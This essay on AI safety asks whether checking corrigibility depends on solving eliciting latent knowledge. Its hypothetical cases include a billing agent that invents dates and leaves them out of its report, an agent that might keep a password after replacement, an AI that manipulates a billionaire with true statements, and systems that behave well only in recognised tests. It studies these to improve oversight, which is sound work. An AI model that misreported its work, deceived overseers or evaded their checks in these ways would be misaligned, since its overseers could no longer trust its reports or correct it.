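# Whether checking that an AI is corrigible depends on solving honest self-reporting

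## Corrigibility, self-reports and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates and assists attempts by its overseers, the people in charge of it, to correct it, alter it or shut it down. AI safety researchers want this property because they doubt that anyone will get a powerful system's goals exactly right on the first try. Corrigibility lets overseers fix mistakes later, but only the mistakes they know about.

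Suppose a company has an AI agent move twelve years of billing records into a new database. The agent works alone for nine hours. It finds about four hundred old invoices with no date, and because the new database rejects undated records, it fills in plausible dates. The tests pass. The agent's summary doesn't mention the invented dates, and the engineer who set the task reads it, runs a few queries, finds nothing odd and approves the work. The agent never resists her, and it would stop or undo the migration if she told it to. She gives neither order because she doesn't know that it made up the dates.

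To confirm that such an agent is corrigible, an overseer seems to need to know whether it would tell her about faults like the four hundred dates. The agent may be the only party that knows about them. If so, she can check its corrigibility only after someone has solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a capable system to report honestly what it believes about things its overseers cannot observe. Or perhaps partial transparency would be enough, meaning evidence that reveals some faults, or reveals them with some error rate, and guarantees nothing about the rest.

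### What corrigibility asks of a system

The notion entered the technical literature with a workshop paper in which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions for a corrigible system:

1. It must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
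4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The second and third of these are about information because of an incentive that the paper describes. Suppose a system maximizes some measure of success *U*, but its programmers meant to give it a different measure, *U\**. If they find out, they will change the system, which is a loss by the standard of *U*. So the system does better by *U* if the programmers go on believing that *U* and *U\** are the same. The deception that worries Soares and colleagues therefore concerns the fault that needs correcting. They don't think a penalty for deception would solve the problem, since it gives the system a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers' beliefs that fall outside the definition of "deception".

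The four conditions do not clearly cover the billing case. The duty to notify applies to broken safety measures, and a guessed invoice date is not a safety measure. The duty to assist applies to the programmers' attempts at correction, and the engineer made none. The conditions therefore cover the case only if a summary that leaves out the dates counts as deceiving her, and the 2015 paper does not define deception precisely enough to settle that. *Corrigibility*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, comes closer to covering the case. It states that a corrigible agent does not deceive its operators, especially about properties of itself that might lead them to modify it, and does not obscure its thought processes from them. However, the article treats actively rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button as a stronger form of corrigibility and leaves it out of the main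 definition, because people might prefer a system that stays passive about its own shutdown.

Of the three works titled *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano's 2017 essay demands the most information from the AI. He says he uses the word in the broadest possible sense. He wants AI systems to help him figure out whether he built the right AI and correct any mistakes he made, stay informed about what the AI is doing and avoid unpleasant surprises, make better decisions, and gain resources and keep effective control of them. He also wants them to ensure that his other AI systems keep doing these things. The billing agent clearly fails this definition, because the engineer is going to be unpleasantly surprised and the agent could have prevented it.

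The narrower definitions only forbid a system to mislead its overseer, while Christiano's requires it to volunteer information. Much of the disagreement about whether corrigibility is easy to check comes from authors using different definitions, because an overseer can often see whether a system obeyed an order but much less often whether it withheld information.

### Why corrigibility looks easier to check than the work itself

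Corrigibility appeals most to people who doubt that humans can grade the work of systems more capable than themselves. An engineer who programs worse than her AI agent cannot reliably tell good code from code that only looks good, but she seems to need no such expertise to tell whether the agent stopped when she told it to. If she can tell that, she does not need to grade every piece of work correctly, because she can notice the consequences of a mistake she missed and correct it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes corrigibility's appeal as that of a safety net, which would let developers test and improve AI systems in dangerous settings without fearing that the systems are looking for ways to get around them.

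Christiano argued that one can predict that a person wants her robot to turn off when she presses the button, or that she does not want to be lied to, without an accurate model of her preferences. He wrote that judging from a description whether a proposed action misleads somebody is a relatively easy prediction problem, at least compared with inventing a cleverly deceptive course of action. He also thought that a system that came close enough to corrigibility would keep becoming more corrigible, an idea he called a basin of attraction.

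This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a person who has to judge from an incomplete description of the action. In Christiano's essay, the AI does most of the judging. It has a full description of the action and predicts what its overseer would object to before it acts. The engineer has only the agent's summary. If someone told her that the agent had invented four hundred dates and not mentioned it, she would need no skill to see that the summary misled her, but she doesn't have that information.

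It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system has accepted a correction. Arbital describes programmers who replace a system's goals and see every sign that the replacement worked, while the old goals remain in some obscured part of the system. Soares and colleagues mention, in a footnote, a system that behaves as its programmers intend only until it is powerful enough to escape correction. Either system would pass an overseer's tests. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* adds that corrigibility has to hold in new situations and at new levels of capability, because those are what people want a safety net for. It argues that corrigibility is especially hard to train and gets harder as systems get smarter.

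Christiano set aside the question of how reliably a trained system would behave outside its training, though he named adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke failures) as the most likely remedy. He also thought it was already possible to write code that was reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably". A system may therefore be corrigible without anyone being able to confirm it. Checkable corrigibility, which overseers can confirm from the evidence available to them, is harder to achieve.

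### The guarded vault

Four years later, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used an imaginary vault holding a diamond to explain the problem of a system that knows things it does not report. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the vault's many anti-theft mechanisms are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. At the core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for sequences of actions whose predicted footage would win approval.

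A person can follow the simpler sequences, but can judge the others only by their footage. In some plans with flawless footage, a thief may have taken the diamond while a photograph of it hangs in front of the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the report, points out that the photograph provides the good-looking footage that training rewarded, so nobody has outwitted the AI. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would work against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they dislike the prospect of an owner who keeps buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system.

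They are hopeful because the predictor must have the missing information somewhere. It could hardly predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the thief has left unless something inside it represented the photograph. A system picks up this kind of knowledge because it helps with the task, without being asked to put it into words. In his talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gave the simpler example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video, which may work out the positions and velocities of the objects in it.

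The natural approach is to ask the AI, so Christiano and colleagues imagine giving the predictor another output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" When the trainers do not understand a plan, they cannot reward right answers about it, because they do not know which answers are right. But they can train the reporter on easy situations, where a weak AI runs the vault and people are confident about what happened, and hope that it also answers the hard questions honestly.

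Two quite different reporters would do equally well in that training. One, the direct translator, looks up what the predictor has concluded and puts it into human terms. The other, which the report calls the human simulator, instead works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe, and says that. Suppose the training set contains 10,000 questions and people labelled every one correctly. The predictor's belief and the human's belief then coincide on each question, so both reporters make zero errors and the score gives no reason to prefer either. Their answers differ only on plans that people cannot follow. When the photograph hangs in front of the lens, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

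If the people get a single label wrong, the translator disagrees with that label and has one error, while the simulator reproduces the mistake and still has none. Wrong labels therefore favour the simulator, the reporter that nobody wants. Christiano and colleagues consider this the lesser worry because they see several ways to make errors rare, and because a method that favoured honesty with perfect labels would still do so with a few wrong ones.

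Much of the report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) consists of proposed repairs and the cases that defeat them. One proposal is to have a person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels herself, since she knows what she did. This penalises a reporter that copies the watchers, but not one that reasons as well as a person possibly could from the same footage. Such a reporter would see through every trick a human operator could devise but miss those that only the AI could think of. Another proposal is to favour simple reporters. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so translating its conclusion should be simpler than simulating a whole human observer. But if the predictor represents the room atom by atom, the translation may be more complicated than the simulation. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between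 an AI's model of the world and a human's.

None of the repairs met the report's standard, which is that the training should work however learning shapes the system. A method that fails this severe standard on paper may still work on many actual systems. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) renamed the bad reporter the evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be human. They proved that training on behaviour alone cannot rule it out with certainty.

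The questions in the vault story are about a diamond and a camera. Christiano and colleagues chose them so that nobody would need to ask what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying", and they list clarifying the concept of corrigibility among the tasks they were not attempting. This choice matters a good deal for corrigibility because the engineer in the billing case has questions about the agent ("Did you guess it?") as well as about the world ("What is the true date of this invoice?"). A reader commenting on Christiano's 2017 essay asks how he got from corrigibility to ELK and what problems the two share, and remarks that the one comment that seems relevant does not explain this.

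### Honest, truthful and faithful answers

An evaluation simulator can say a great many true things, so it helps to have separate words for the ways in which an answer can be good. Friedl and colleagues supply exact definitions for two of them. Let a question ask for the value of some variable *Y*, say the date of a particular invoice. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if *y* is the most probable value of *Y* according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent has observed:

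Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations) for every possible value *ŷ*.

Truthfulness may be too much to require of an AI, since even a capable system does not know everything, but a system can always be honest by giving its best guess. Its honest answers will also be true if it is capable enough and well enough placed to guess right. Otherwise, an honest system can say false things and do damage. *Even the subproblem of ensuring that the AI's answers are informative* describes an AI with a biased understanding of moral philosophy that sets out the arguments for some conclusion. Its user asks a series of questions, gets an honest answer to each, notices nothing wrong and ends up convinced of something false.

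An agent can be honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition without revealing how unsure it is. In the billing case, suppose the agent thinks 3 March 2016 is the most likely date for an invoice but gives it a probability of only 4 percent. If the engineer asks for the date and the agent answers "3 March 2016", the answer is honest in this sense because the agent gives no other date a higher probability. But the engineer can't tell from the answer that the date is a guess. To find out, she has to think to ask how sure the agent is.

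That further question calls for a self-report, a statement by the system about its own plans, uncertainties, errors or past actions. A self-report is faithful when it matches what actually went on in the system. Barring luck, this requires both honesty and self-knowledge. Suppose the engineer does find one of the odd dates and asks where it came from. The agent replies that it estimated the date from neighbouring invoice numbers. It believes this, so the reply is honest. But the agent actually copied the date from the previous record and has no access to the computation that did so, so the reply is unfaithful. A complete solution to ELK would give the engineer the agent's beliefs about itself, but those beliefs could still be wrong.

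### Who else could know

How much an AI's honest self-reporting matters to an overseer depends on whether she can get the same information another way. Her options differ for the AI's plans, uncertainties and errors.

A plan that the agent has not begun to carry out may exist only in the agent. Many systems now write out a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts, and an overseer can read the plan if it appears there. Once the agent acts, the plan also leaves traces in files and logs, but an overseer can have these traces without understanding the plan. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator. The drone infers the shapes and distances of the objects around it from these measurements, while the operator sees the same data and cannot interpret it. The engineer could easily have the same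 difficulty with nine hours of logs from a billing migration.

Uncertainty is the hardest of these for an outsider to detect, because it may leave no trace in the finished work. In the new database, an invented date looks like any other date. The engineer can check a thousand entries that the agent called certain against the paper invoices and find out how often they are correct. But she can't learn from this average which entries the agent guessed, and unless the agent recorded its doubts at the time, only the agent can tell her.

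Errors are different because they are in the work, where other people can find them. A second engineer might notice one, or a customer who gets a reminder for a bill she paid years ago. A better instrument may also make observable what nobody can observe today. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had only inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Gottfried Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. The agent may be unaware of its own errors, so an honest report would omit them, but someone else may still find them by searching. Such searches take time, and an overseer has to decide where to look. The engineer could have checked the four hundred dates against the paper invoices in an afternoon, but nobody had told her which dates to check.

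## The argument that correction depends on honest reports

The engineer's trouble with the invented dates is an instance of a general argument about correcting capable AI systems:

1. Overseers can correct a fault only if they know about it.
2. A sufficiently capable system will have some faults that nobody but the system knows about.
3. Overseers therefore need the system to report those faults.
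4. A report helps them only if they have good reason to trust it.
5. Finding good reason to trust reports about things that overseers cannot observe is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Therefore, checkable corrigibility is at least as hard to achieve as a solution to ELK.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses a closely related argument. Critics have objected that ELK is an obstacle to any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that relies on an AI's honesty, since a capable model's outputs need not reflect what it believes or intends. The version above is specifically about correction. Two of its premises are empirical. Evidence about actual systems could show that other people do know about the faults that matter, or that overseers can learn of them without a report. The other premises are conceptual and depend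 on what correction, trust and ELK are.

### What the premises rest on

Soares and colleagues describe the AI systems of 2015 as correctable because people who discover a bug can stop the system and modify it. A targeted repair does require finding the fault first, but people can also correct a system without knowing what is wrong. The engineer could restore last night's backup on a vague suspicion, without knowing that the agent had invented any dates, and that would undo the damage. It would also discard nine hours of mostly good work, and the agent would probably invent the dates again on its next run.

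Capable systems may have faults that nobody else knows about. Friedl and colleagues call a fact latent when the party asking about it cannot observe it. They argue that an AI might still know such a fact because it may observe more, or infer more from the same observations. There is decent evidence that models know things they don't report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which language models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and others in which researchers found patterns in a model's internal activity that carry information about what is true. It concludes that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. However, experimenters have to know the right answers themselves to check whether a model's confidence was justified. Such experiments can show that a model's output leaves out something the model knows,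 but they can't easily show that it knows something no person could find out. That claim requires extrapolating to more capable systems.

The premise that overseers need a report looks like the weakest one, at least if "report" means something the system chooses to tell them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) treats ELK as a search for patterns in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that point to the truth even when the answer is false. An overseer with such a method would not need the system to be candid. She would still have solved a form of ELK, though, so the conclusion still holds if "report" includes anything she can read out of the system. By contrast, audits, second opinions and customer complaints can reveal a fault without revealing anything about what the system knows, though how many of the important faults they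 reveal is an empirical question.

An overseer can act on an AI's admission of a fault without much trust, because she can check it, but she has to trust a denial. Suppose the billing agent reports that it made up about four hundred dates and attaches a list. The engineer can pull twenty of the listed paper invoices and compare the dates. If the agent instead reports that every date comes from the old records, she has nothing in particular to look up. Say there are 60,000 invoices. If she checks 100 at random, the chance that she misses all four hundred invented dates is (1 − 400/60,000)^100, or about 51 percent. She needs about 450 checks to bring that down to 5 percent. If the agent invented only one date, 450 checks would find it less than 1 percent of the time, so she has to trust a denial most when the fault is rare.

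Even a true denial may not be enough. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't get through all the albums, so the valet can influence the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. If an AI did the valet's job and the billionaire asked what it was trying to achieve, it could answer that it was allowing him to write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specifies. Armstrong remarks that this "wouldn't even be a lie". But the billionaire also needs to know that the AI hasn't left out anything that would change his mind, and he can't learn that just from knowing that each of its sentences is true.

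The last premise is nearly true by definition. Developers can't grade answers about what they can't observe, so any trust in those answers has to come from something other than grading. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a design in which a component called the Explainer has to state the hidden variables its explanation relies on, and training penalises explanations whose stated probabilities are inconsistent with each other. According to the paper, though, the system might hold beliefs in a non-verbal form that the Explainer cannot express. This design would give the engineer no reason to think that the missing dates were not among those beliefs.

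### Why penalties for deception do not supply the trust

Soares and colleagues argue that punishing a system whenever it deceives its developers leaves its motive for deception in place, so penalties may not make its reports trustworthy. They make the argument in words, but a numerical example makes it easier to follow.

Take an agent with the wrong goal, which knows that its programmers will replace the goal if they find out. Let *B* be how much the agent gains, by the standard of its present goal, if they leave it alone. For each thing the agent might do, *a*, let *p*(*a*) be the probability that they leave it alone. Let *d*(*a*) be 1 if the action meets the programmers' written definition of deception and 0 if it doesn't, and let *P* be the penalty. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

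*p*(*a*) · *B* − *d*(*a*) · *P*.

Suppose *B* is 100. If the agent admits that its goal is wrong, there is a 10 percent chance that the programmers leave it alone, so admitting is worth 10. A flat lie works 90 percent of the time and is worth 90 − *P*. A misleading summary made up of true sentences works 80 percent of the time and is worth 80, because the definition of deception doesn't cover it. The agent lies if there is no penalty, but a penalty of 50 reduces the value of lying to 40, so the agent writes the misleading summary instead. Raising the penalty further, even to a million, changes nothing, because it applies only to the kind of deception the programmers thought of.

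Soares and colleagues object to the search for such loopholes even if it finds none. They think programmers have already made a mistake when they have a computer run a search that would harm them if it succeeded, however confident they are that it will fail. Similarly, they argue, if a toaster design burns the bread, adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil is not a sensible next step. They want systems that never have an incentive to deceive, but admit they don't know how to build one.

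This argument applies to an agent that already has a goal to protect and understands that it would lose the goal by being honest. The billing agent may instead have left out the dates because its trainers preferred short, tidy summaries. If so, it has no underlying motive that would persist after the penalty, and marking it down for omissions might teach it to mention more. But the trainers can mark down only the omissions they notice. An agent that learned to mention only what a grader would notice was missing would do just as well in training as one that learned to mention everything important. Such an agent resembles the evaluation simulator, and it needs no wish to deceive anybody. Whether or not the agent has a goal to protect, the engineer can't conclude from the existence of a penalty that a summary reporting no problems means there were none.

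### Plans, uncertainties and errors

The argument is not equally good for everything an overseer might want to know.

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's servers, and the company intends to replace it in the spring. The manager asks whether it will hand over all the passwords then, and it says yes. Until spring, she has nothing to compare the answer with. She can stage a rehearsal, but a system that planned to keep one password would have good reason to behave well in any rehearsal it recognised. If the answer turns out to be false, she may by then have lost the access she needs to correct the agent. The premises mostly hold here, except that the agent may not have a plan yet, so it could honestly say yes in January and do something else in April.

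This case matters more than the others because corrigibility is largely the same sort of fact, about what a system will do if people try to correct it. ELK research has also put this case off. Christiano and colleagues set the vault example aside when they discuss trained models that contain a process that itself searches for good plans, and write that they have very little idea how hard ELK will be in such models. So a method that elicited the diamond's location might not elicit the agent's intentions about the passwords.

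Uncertainty is different. A system that reads chest X-rays labels one of them "clear" although it puts the chance of a tumour at 30 percent. Nothing on the film shows the doctor this doubt, so the premise that only the system knows holds very well. But in time the hospital will usually learn whether the patient had a tumour, and developers can use that. They can ask for a probability *q* and charge the system (1 − *q*)² if there is a tumour and *q*² if there isn't. If the system believes the chance is *p*, its expected charge is

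*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. With *p* = 0.3, saying 30 percent costs 0.21 on average and saying zero costs 0.30. A system trained in this way has a reason to state its real doubts, at least about questions whose answers eventually come out. That is a large exception to the claim that overseers cannot grade reports about what they do not observe. It doesn't help with a question that nobody will ever settle, such as the true date of an invoice when the paper copy is lost.

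The argument is weakest for ordinary errors. A system translating a contract might misunderstand a clause and render "may" as "must". A solution to ELK wouldn't help the lawyer who checks the translation, because the system doesn't know about the mistake. The argument is somewhat stronger if the system notices on page 30 that its translation on page 3 must have been wrong and carries on anyway. It then knows of an error that the lawyer doesn't, although she could still find it.

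### Being corrigible and being known to be corrigible

A system can be corrigible even if no one can show that it is. Suppose the billing agent does admit its faults. It tells the engineer about the four hundred dates, she checks a few, and she has it mark them as unknown. She didn't need proof that the agent was honest, because its being honest was enough. To correct faults that only the system knows about, overseers need honest reports, but to conclude that no such faults remain, they also need to know that the reports are honest. The step from "a report helps" to "a report helps only if they can trust it" confuses these two requirements.

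Still, a company deciding whether to let an agent work on its billing records needs evidence of how the agent will behave. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that nobody has a perfect "corrigibility-meter". With one, he says, trainers could modify a system every time the meter showed a lapse, and he would happily accept that the system would become corrigible and stay that way. But many aspects of corrigibility are hard to measure, including the motivation behind a particular action. Without the meter, the hope that corrigible systems will remain corrigible (the basin of attraction) depends on the system monitoring itself, which he considers much more fragile.

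A comment under *The limits of corrigibility* illustrates why behaviour is not enough to show that an AI is corrigible. The billionaire now wants to give his money to charity, and his AI talks to him about charities' administrative costs. The AI is behaving corrigibly if it does this because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not if it does this because administrative costs make charities easier for it to evaluate. The conversation could be word for word the same in both cases. The commenter agrees that nobody has a good test for an AI's bad motivations, but thinks the problem looks tractable. In the same discussion, Christiano suggests questioning the system until any lie becomes hard to sustain.

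The missing meter only partly supports the argument from honest reports. It supports the claim that corrigibility is hard to check, but not the claim that overseers must rely on the system's reports to check it, since a meter might work by examining the system's internals. One of Byrnes's own hopes is for better transparency tools, together with a definition of corrigibility that could be computed with them. Using such tools to recover the system's beliefs about its own motives would again be a form of ELK, but using them to detect some physical signature of resistance to correction would not.

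### Whether the conclusion follows

One problem is normally said to be at least as hard as another if a solution to the first could be used to solve the second. Whether checking corrigibility is at least as hard as ELK in this sense depends on what corrigibility includes. If an overseer could confirm that a system was corrigible in the broad sense of Christiano's 2017 essay, which includes keeping people informed and helping them avoid unpleasant surprises, she could ask it where the diamond was and believe the answer. She would then have what a solution to ELK would provide, at least for that system. If she could confirm only the basic property in the Arbital article, that the system doesn't interfere with attempts to correct it, she could be certain that it would stop when told to and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault. If she could also confirm that it met Arbital's requirement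 not to deceive its operators about itself, she would get honest answers about the system, but not necessarily about the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that always works, but the engineer wants to know whether one particular agent's reports are honest. She could have quite good evidence that they are even if nobody knew how to guarantee the same for the next agent. The argument gives no reason why checking this one agent requires a general solution.

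The engineer might seem to need much less than ELK because she has fewer questions. The Alignment Research Center describes the goal of ELK as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, those with an unambiguous right answer that the model knows. There are an enormous number of these, and the engineer would be satisfied with an honest answer to one: did anything happen that I would want to know about? Similarly, Christiano and colleagues observe that the vault's owner would only need to ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room, because a "no" would be reason to reject the plan even if the owner never understood how the trick worked.

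But asking fewer questions doesn't make the problem much easier, because an evaluation simulator would get even this one question wrong whenever the owner most needed the right answer. Accepting less reliability helps more. A reporter that admitted to nine hidden faults in ten would fail Christiano and colleagues' standard completely, but the engineer would still be glad to have it. Its usefulness to her would depend on how bad the tenth fault was and whether she could still repair the damage when she discovered it.

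Checking corrigibility overlaps a good deal with Christiano and colleagues' version of ELK, but neither problem contains the other. In one respect, checking corrigibility requires more. Christiano and colleagues confine themselves to narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that the person asking already has the concepts to understand. They think there is a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely, but they say it would not reveal subtle manipulation. In their example, a brilliant marketer who cares only about making paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for a person to see. Five years later, she decides to devote her life to making paperclips, and she can review everything that happened to her in between and find nothing wrong. They hope to deal with this by other means, such as comparing her with the versions of herself who would have seen a different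 advertisement. A corrigible system must not manipulate its overseers, so an overseer with a complete solution to narrow ELK would still need another way to check for subtle manipulation.

### Whether the argument proves too much

People often correct things that don't report honestly on themselves, so correction can't depend on honest reports. Employers catch embezzlers, tax inspectors find undeclared income, and mechanics repair brakes that can't report their own faults. Soares and colleagues mention a case from AI research. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They discovered, without any report from the circuit, that one of the designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

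The obvious objection is that the people in these examples are roughly as capable as whatever they are checking. An auditor understands accounts about as well as an embezzler does. The circuit was strange, but it did not model Bird and Layzell or act to prevent them from inspecting it. Christiano and colleagues instead imagine AI systems building a factory in Tanzania so complicated that people cannot tell whether it is making tiny drones that will kill everyone. An inspector could visit the factory every day and learn nothing useful. An employer who discovers embezzlement late can still dismiss the embezzler, but Soares and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems may be very difficult to correct without their cooperation, particularly if they have built other systems or heavily modified themselves.

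I find it hard to see how anyone could deny that a large enough gap in capability would make the argument sound.

But the relevant gap is in the ability to check the work, and this can be much smaller than the gap in the ability to do it. A weak chess player who could never beat a grandmaster can still see that the grandmaster has moved a rook diagonally. Errors at the factory may never be this easy to spot, but errors in the billing records can be, because anyone who can read an invoice can see that a date is wrong once she has the paper copy.

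Overseers also have powers over an AI system that no employer has over an employee. The engineer can return the agent to the state it was in before it started, change the records and run the job again. She could take a hundred invoices whose dates she knows, delete the dates, and see what the agent puts in their place. This would take nine hours of computer time and would reveal the agent's habit of inventing dates without relying on its summary. The test would work on an agent that had merely learned to write tidy summaries, but it might not work on one that could tell the test invoices from the real ones and left the dates blank only on the test invoices.

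## The replies that partial transparency is enough

Some people who think partial transparency is enough say that overseers can act on very little knowledge or can catch a dishonest system by questioning it. Others expect the system to bring up its own faults if its developers got it roughly right to begin with.

### Stopping without a diagnosis

Shutdown and rollback (returning a system or its records to an earlier state) work the same way whatever the fault is, so an engineer whose billing agent is behaving strangely needs to know only that something is wrong. To repair the damage, she also needs a good copy to go back to, and the damage must be limited to things she can restore. Restoring the database won't recall emails the agent has already sent to four hundred customers about debts they don't owe.

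But the invented dates gave no sign that anything was wrong, so the engineer had no more reason to restore the backup that night than on any other. An overseer who acts only when she notices something odd will miss the faults that look like success, and those are the faults she needed the system to report.

But she doesn't have to wait for a sign. Banks commonly make employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off, so that someone else does their work and may discover unsuspected fraud. The engineer could similarly have a different agent repeat part of every migration and compare the results. She could also let the agent do only what she can undo, and have a person review everything else first. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a similar precaution, in which the agent itself asks for advice before any irreversible or ambiguous decision. That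 depends on the agent recognising such decisions, whereas an agent with no access to the email server can't send the emails whatever it thinks of them. These precautions take time and make the agent less useful. Formal models can be used to work out how good an overseer's evidence has to be to justify the losses from stopping the agent.

Rollback doesn't stop the agent from inventing dates, so its developers still have to change it. Jeremy Gillen points out in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the easiest way to do this is to collect examples of the bad behaviour and train against them. The behaviour then goes away, but the developers don't know whether they removed its cause or taught the system to pass their tests. So an overseer who doesn't know the cause can limit the damage but can't be confident that the agent is fixed.

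### Questioning the system about its aims

Perhaps an overseer can get the diagnosis by asking for it. Christiano proposed a way to do this in 2018, in the discussion under Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility*. Armstrong had argued that nobody can define corrigibility by listing forbidden techniques such as threats and tricks, because an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation would not need them.

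Christiano imagined his AI talking to him to make him value something, X, without his realising it. He asks what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants him to believe X, he tells it that it has misunderstood, because he doesn't want it to influence his beliefs in ways he hasn't endorsed, and a corrigible AI changes its behaviour. If it lies, he asks related questions and will probably notice that the answers are inconsistent. The AI can make them consistent only by telling more lies, each a more brazen failure of corrigibility than the last. Christiano thought a series of such tests could show whether an AI was behaving corrigibly or telling an elaborate set of lies, and he liked that there were no unclear cases between the two.

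The billing agent shows why there might be no stable option between honesty and complete deception. It could tell the engineer that it invented the dates, or it could fail to mention this and deny it clumsily when she asks. It could also forge four hundred paper invoices to match the dates and lie to everyone who inquires. The clumsy denial would make her angrier than the invented dates, so an agent that wants her approval gets a better rating by being honest or by deceiving her completely.

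However, the engineer may not be able to tell two cases apart even if they differ greatly. If the agent's cover-up is good enough, it gives the same answers as an honest agent. The test works only if lying consistently is too hard for the system, which depends on how good the questioner is compared with the system. Christiano remarked that his distinction could be a reasonable definition of corrigibility even if nobody ran the test in most cases, and he may be right, but the engineer still needs a test she can run.

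An evaluation simulator is an even bigger problem for Christiano's test because it doesn't need to construct an elaborate set of lies. People's beliefs about a billing migration are mostly consistent, so the simulator's answers are too. Astral Codex Ten describes a person asking such a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model works out what the person is most likely to believe and says yes. It would answer further questions the same way, and its answers might never contradict each other. The simulator fits neither of Christiano's groups, since it isn't corrigible and doesn't construct elaborate lies.

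A simulator's answers depend on who is asking, and an overseer could try to exploit this. Suppose two engineers question separate copies of the billing agent, and only one of them knows that the old database had gaps. An honest agent tells both that it filled in the missing dates. A simulator might admit this to the engineer who knows about the gaps and tell the other that every date came from the old records, and the mismatch would expose it. But a simulator that always gave the answer that would satisfy the best-informed person who might check would tell both engineers the same thing. Even when the answers differ, the comparison can reveal only what one of the engineers already knew. Experiments are needed to find out how often questioning catches actual models.

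Armstrong's objection to the test was different. He said it's trivial to mislead a person with truthful answers, especially for an AI that has something to gain by it. His example was the AI that truthfully told the billionaire it was helping him write his will. The test therefore depends heavily on whether the AI actually informs the person who asks. Another participant in the discussion suggested that an AI that sees several ways to convince the billionaire about which charity to choose should ideally tell him all of them and ask which he would endorse. The billionaire could then object if he later found out that the AI had left one off the list, though he couldn't tell from the list itself whether it was complete. Armstrong thought that getting accurate and informative answers might be a solvable part of the problem, either by training on examples or by formal methods.

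Honesty may not be enough even if the overseer can get it. Wei Dai made this point in the same discussion with the example of an honest AI whose biased understanding of moral philosophy leads its user to a false conclusion. The AI openly says it thinks the user should probably value X. But it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its efforts to make its arguments easy to understand also make them very convincing.

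Christiano's test can't catch this AI because the AI isn't lying. A complete solution to ELK wouldn't catch it either, since the solution would report a belief the AI sincerely holds. Christiano more or less accepted the point. He wanted an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, and he did not expect one that eliminates the possibility of moral error. He added that such an AI could be careful about irreversible commitments, as a person would be. This seems right, but it means that an overseer who has confirmed her AI is honest still has a reason to get a second opinion from someone with different biases.

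### Whether questions about intentions are easier

Christiano's test is to ask the AI what it is trying to do, and perhaps an overseer should stick to questions of that sort. People don't understand an enormous number of facts about a factory, but to check corrigibility they may need the answers to only a few questions. Is the system trying to change my mind without my knowledge? Is it hiding anything from me? Would it resist if I turned it off? The same questions apply whether the system runs a factory or keeps accounts, so developers could spend years getting good at asking them. People also know what it means to mislead somebody, even if they don't know how the factory works.

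The system probably also knows what its overseer would call misleading. In a 2017 essay, Christiano points out that as an agent gets smarter, it gets better at predicting what its overseer would object to. He thought that if developers could soon build systems that predict this well enough to be corrigible, they could expect much more capable successors to have the same ability. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that smarter systems are harder to make corrigible. Both claims can be true, because a system can understand what its overseer would call misleading and still mislead her.

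Asking a question in many ways helps a lot if the answers can go wrong independently of each other. If each wording has a 10 percent chance of exposing a lie, twenty independent wordings would expose it with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. But if the system works out once what the questioner wants to hear and then rephrases it twenty times, the chance stays near 10 percent. An evaluation simulator would do this, so an overseer can't assume that twenty reassuring answers are twenty separate pieces of evidence.

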